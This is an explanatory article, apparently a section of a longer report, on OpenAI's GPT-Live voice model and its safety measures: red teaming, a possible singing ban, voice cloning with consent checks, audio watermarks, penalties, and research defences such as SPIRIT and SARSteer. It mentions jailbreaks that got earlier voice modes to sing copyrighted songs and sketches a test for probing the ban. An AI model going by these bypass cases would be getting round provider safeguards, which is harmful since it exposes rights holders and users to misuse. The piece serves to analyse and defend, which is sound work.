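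OpenAI's red teamers began testing GPT-Live before it had any safety training, which gave the company a baseline, and completed two more rounds as the model improved. OpenAI doesn't say how many attacks still worked at the end. As *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* points out, OpenAI compared GPT-Live only with its own earlier product, so the results don't show how it ranks against rivals.

The scores are for the July 2026 models, which OpenAI has since replaced with GPT-Live-1.1. In announcing the update, OpenAI mentioned more natural accents and a wider range of phrases to use while searching, but not safety.

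### What became of the singing ban?

OpenAI may have dropped its ban on singing, but it hasn't announced this. In 2024 OpenAI listed copyrighted content among the risks it had evaluated for GPT-4o. The GPT-Live system card doesn't list copyright as a test category, and neither the card nor the launch announcement mentions singing. OpenAI says on its current help page that users can ask for a different tone, pace or style, which could cover a lullaby but doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT will sing one.

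The GPT-Live card doesn't mention the singing ban, but this is weak evidence that the ban is gone, because the card is only five pages long and leaves out much else. The old ban was in an unpublished system prompt, and GPT-Live's prompt could contain a similar line today. OpenAI might also have trained the new model not to sing, or kept a filter for music.

Nobody seems to have published a proper test of whether providers' responses have worked. People do post informal experiments with GPT-Live, but on other subjects. In one described by Gizmodo, the TikTok user Husk asked how many times the letter E appears in "seventeen", and GPT-Live answered two instead of four.

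To test whether OpenAI still bans GPT-Live from all singing, one could ask it in many separate conversations for a song that is out of copyright, a newly invented tune and a current hit. If it sang the first two but refused the hit, OpenAI would probably have replaced the total ban with a narrower rule on copyright. If it refused all three, that would suggest the ban is still in place. If it sang all three, the result would be harder to interpret, because there might be no rule or an ineffective one.

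The chord game might also work differently on GPT-Live. When a call becomes too long for the model's context window, the system shortens the record of the conversation and moves the call to another copy of the model. This could help the model keep following its rules if instructions lose influence as a conversation grows. But AJ Smith's game with AVM lasted only a few songs, so a similar one would probably end before the call was moved.

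A ban in ChatGPT's system prompt would not automatically cover other companies' GPT-Live products, because developers write their own system prompts. A restaurant that doesn't want its booking line to sing may have to add that instruction to its own prompt.

### Custom voices and watermarks

OpenAI has relaxed one rule about sound, but only for developers, who can now create new voices from a written description or a recording. ChatGPT users still have to choose from preset voices, including some that OpenAI added in October for speakers of French, Hindi and other languages.

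Every customer of OpenAI's API can create a voice from a written description. According to OpenAI's guide, the description can cover qualities such as accent, apparent age, pitch, hoarseness and pace. Developers may not request a child's voice or an imitation of a named person, a public figure or a fictional character.

This rule is easy to apply when a request names a celebrity, but some famous voices are easy to describe without a name. Scarlett Johansson complained in 2024 that a voice resembled hers, and a voice generated from a description could cause a similar dispute. The danger of fraud seems smaller. Thousands of people have a low, raspy voice with a Scottish accent, so a short description is unlikely to produce a voice that would fool the wife of any particular one of them.

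A recording can produce a much closer copy. OpenAI warns that the model reproduces the speaker's tone, rhythm, pauses and habits from a sample of at most one minute. OpenAI therefore limits this option to eligible customers, who must contact its sales team. The speaker must also record a set sentence consenting to the copy, and OpenAI rejects the sample if the voices in the two recordings don't match.

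These steps should stop a thief who has found a podcast clip of someone, since the clip won't contain the consent sentence. They may work less well if the thief can fake that sentence with other software. OpenAI doesn't say in the guide whether it checks for this, so its choice of customers matters a good deal.

The consent sentence also covers only the creation of a synthetic voice, not what the voice may say. An actor who wanted to keep a copied voice out of sexual conversations would need a separate promise from the company using it. Meta made John Cena such a promise, but his voice was still used in sexual conversations.

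OpenAI added watermarks to GPT-Live's audio on 31 July 2026. The watermarks use SynthID, a Google system that changes a recording in ways people can't hear but a detector can find. They cover "supported audio" from ChatGPT's voice mode and the API, and anyone can check a file with OpenAI's public tool.

A watermark doesn't prevent a jailbreak or warn the listener. A father who gets a call in his daughter's voice won't check the audio for one before responding. If he has recorded the call, a bank or the police could check it later, though OpenAI's announcement doesn't say whether the watermark survives a telephone line. A recording without a watermark could still be synthetic, because another company's program could have made it.

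Watermarks could be more useful for checking the evidence about jailbreaks. When Pliny the Liberator posted a clip of "WAP" in 2024, the public had to trust that ChatGPT had performed it. OpenAI's watermark in a similar clip would be good evidence of where the voice came from, though it wouldn't show what the user had said to get the performance.

### The old voices retire

According to McNeal, OpenAI's stated reasons for retiring AVM and Standard, the older cascaded mode, are that it wants a single voice experience and that nearly everyone who uses voice has already moved to GPT-Live. The company hasn't presented the retirement as a response to jailbreaks.

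Some other users are unhappy about this. TechRadar's *I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me* describes a "small but vocal" group who complained on Reddit and X. In a petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), the founder of a Reddit community with more than 1,100 members asks OpenAI to keep Standard alongside GPT-Live. The founder praises Standard's detailed answers, steady pace and clear turn-taking, and argues that predictable speech helps people with accessibility needs.

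Similar complaints have changed OpenAI's plans once before. The company had planned to switch off Standard voice mode on 9 September 2025, leaving only AVM. TechRadar's *ChatGPT users complain about losing Standard voice mode* reports that many users preferred the older sound. *Concern*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes AVM's answers as shallow and often inaccurate, and says AVM couldn't run the custom actions the poster's work depended on. OpenAI abandoned the plan a day after the deadline, according to InternetUA's *Мінус два режими* (2026).

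These users want Standard because they like its manner, not because it is easier to jailbreak. Standard is a cascaded system with an ordinary speech synthesiser, which makes it the ChatGPT voice least able to break the rules about singing or impersonation, so removing it does nothing to enforce them.

The petition's organiser asks supporters not to describe ChatGPT as a romantic partner or say they can't cope without a particular voice, because this could turn the discussion towards AI safety. That makes the supporters' public comments a poor guide to how attached they are. Moving an attached AVM user to GPT-Live may not help, because GPT-Live scored lower on real requests about emotional reliance.

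AVM will remain in use for live video and screen sharing after 11 December. InternetUA reports that some business customers will also switch later, including those that follow FedRAMP, a US government security standard. AVM's weaknesses will still matter for these users for a while.

### Penalties, bounties and children

Since at least 2023, OpenAI's terms of use have forbidden people to bypass its safety measures. The company says it monitors GPT-Live and enforces its policies with the same system it uses for text. Automated monitors for biological and chemical dangers can end a call or degrade the service for someone who repeatedly abuses it. OpenAI also acts against individual users "where necessary".

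These penalties should work best against attacks that need many attempts. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, stopping the user after ten attempts instead of 100 cuts the chance of at least one success from about 87% to about 18%. Penalties do much less against a well-chosen story, which may work on the first or second try.

Penalties can also hurt innocent users if the monitors make mistakes. The blogger who practised Spanish with AVM was eventually interrupted every minute, and a system that counted those interruptions might have classified the stories about scarecrows as persistent abuse. OpenAI doesn't report how often it penalizes people who have broken no rule.

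The company stores audio from GPT-Live and AVM with the transcript for 30 days, and may keep it longer for safety reasons. These recordings give it a better chance of judging such cases correctly, because a reviewer could hear singing or a copied voice that the transcript didn't show.

OpenAI has seldom paid people for finding jailbreaks. Its general bug bounty, launched in 2023, excluded them, along with other problems in what its models say. In 2025 it made an exception and offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that could get GPT-5 to answer a whole set of dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Neither program would have paid for getting a voice assistant to sing, as Smith did with his Beatles duet.

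Other companies' responses have depended on what they want to sell. Meta tightened its limits on sexual role-play after the reports about it, while xAI added an erotic speech setting to Grok.

OpenAI says it trained age-appropriate behaviour into GPT-Live. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can switch voice mode off, and OpenAI may notify them if there are signs of suicidal intent. These controls won't help when a child borrows an adult's phone. The training might help if the model can tell it is talking to a child, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it would.

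### Defences from research

Researchers have tried to strengthen refusals without retraining the model. *SPIRIT* defends against optimised noise hidden in a spoken request by changing some of the model's internal activity while the model processes the audio. The paper reports up to 99% robustness with little loss of usefulness.

*SARSteer* uses a refusal signal taken from text to push the model towards refusing harmful spoken requests. Pushing too hard would make the model refuse harmless questions too, so the method removes the part of the signal that would affect them. The paper reports that the model refused more harmful requests and still answered harmless ones.

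Both methods need access to a model's internal activity. OpenAI could use something similar on GPT-Live, but a developer with only API access could not. The methods may also need adjusting for each model, since removing a refusal pattern had very different effects on the models that Foo and Lee tested.

A provider could instead clean the audio before it reaches the model. Removing noise and echoes might disrupt attacks that depend on precise changes to the sound. It would not stop attacks that work through the words themselves, such as a made-up story, and heavy cleaning could make a quiet speaker harder to understand.

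A guard model that listens to the output could cover more of the rules, since it could detect singing, moaning or a copied voice, which a transcript leaves out. It would have to be extremely accurate because ChatGPT has so many users. If 100 million people each had one innocent voice conversation a week and the guard wrongly stopped one in 1,000, it would interrupt 100,000 conversations a week.

Those mistakes would matter less if the guard didn't always end the conversation. When its confidence was low, it could steer GPT-Live back to ordinary speech. A person reading a nursery rhyme aloud with the chatbot might then notice only that the chanting had stopped. The provider could reserve hanging up for cases where the guard's confidence was very high and the harm would be serious.
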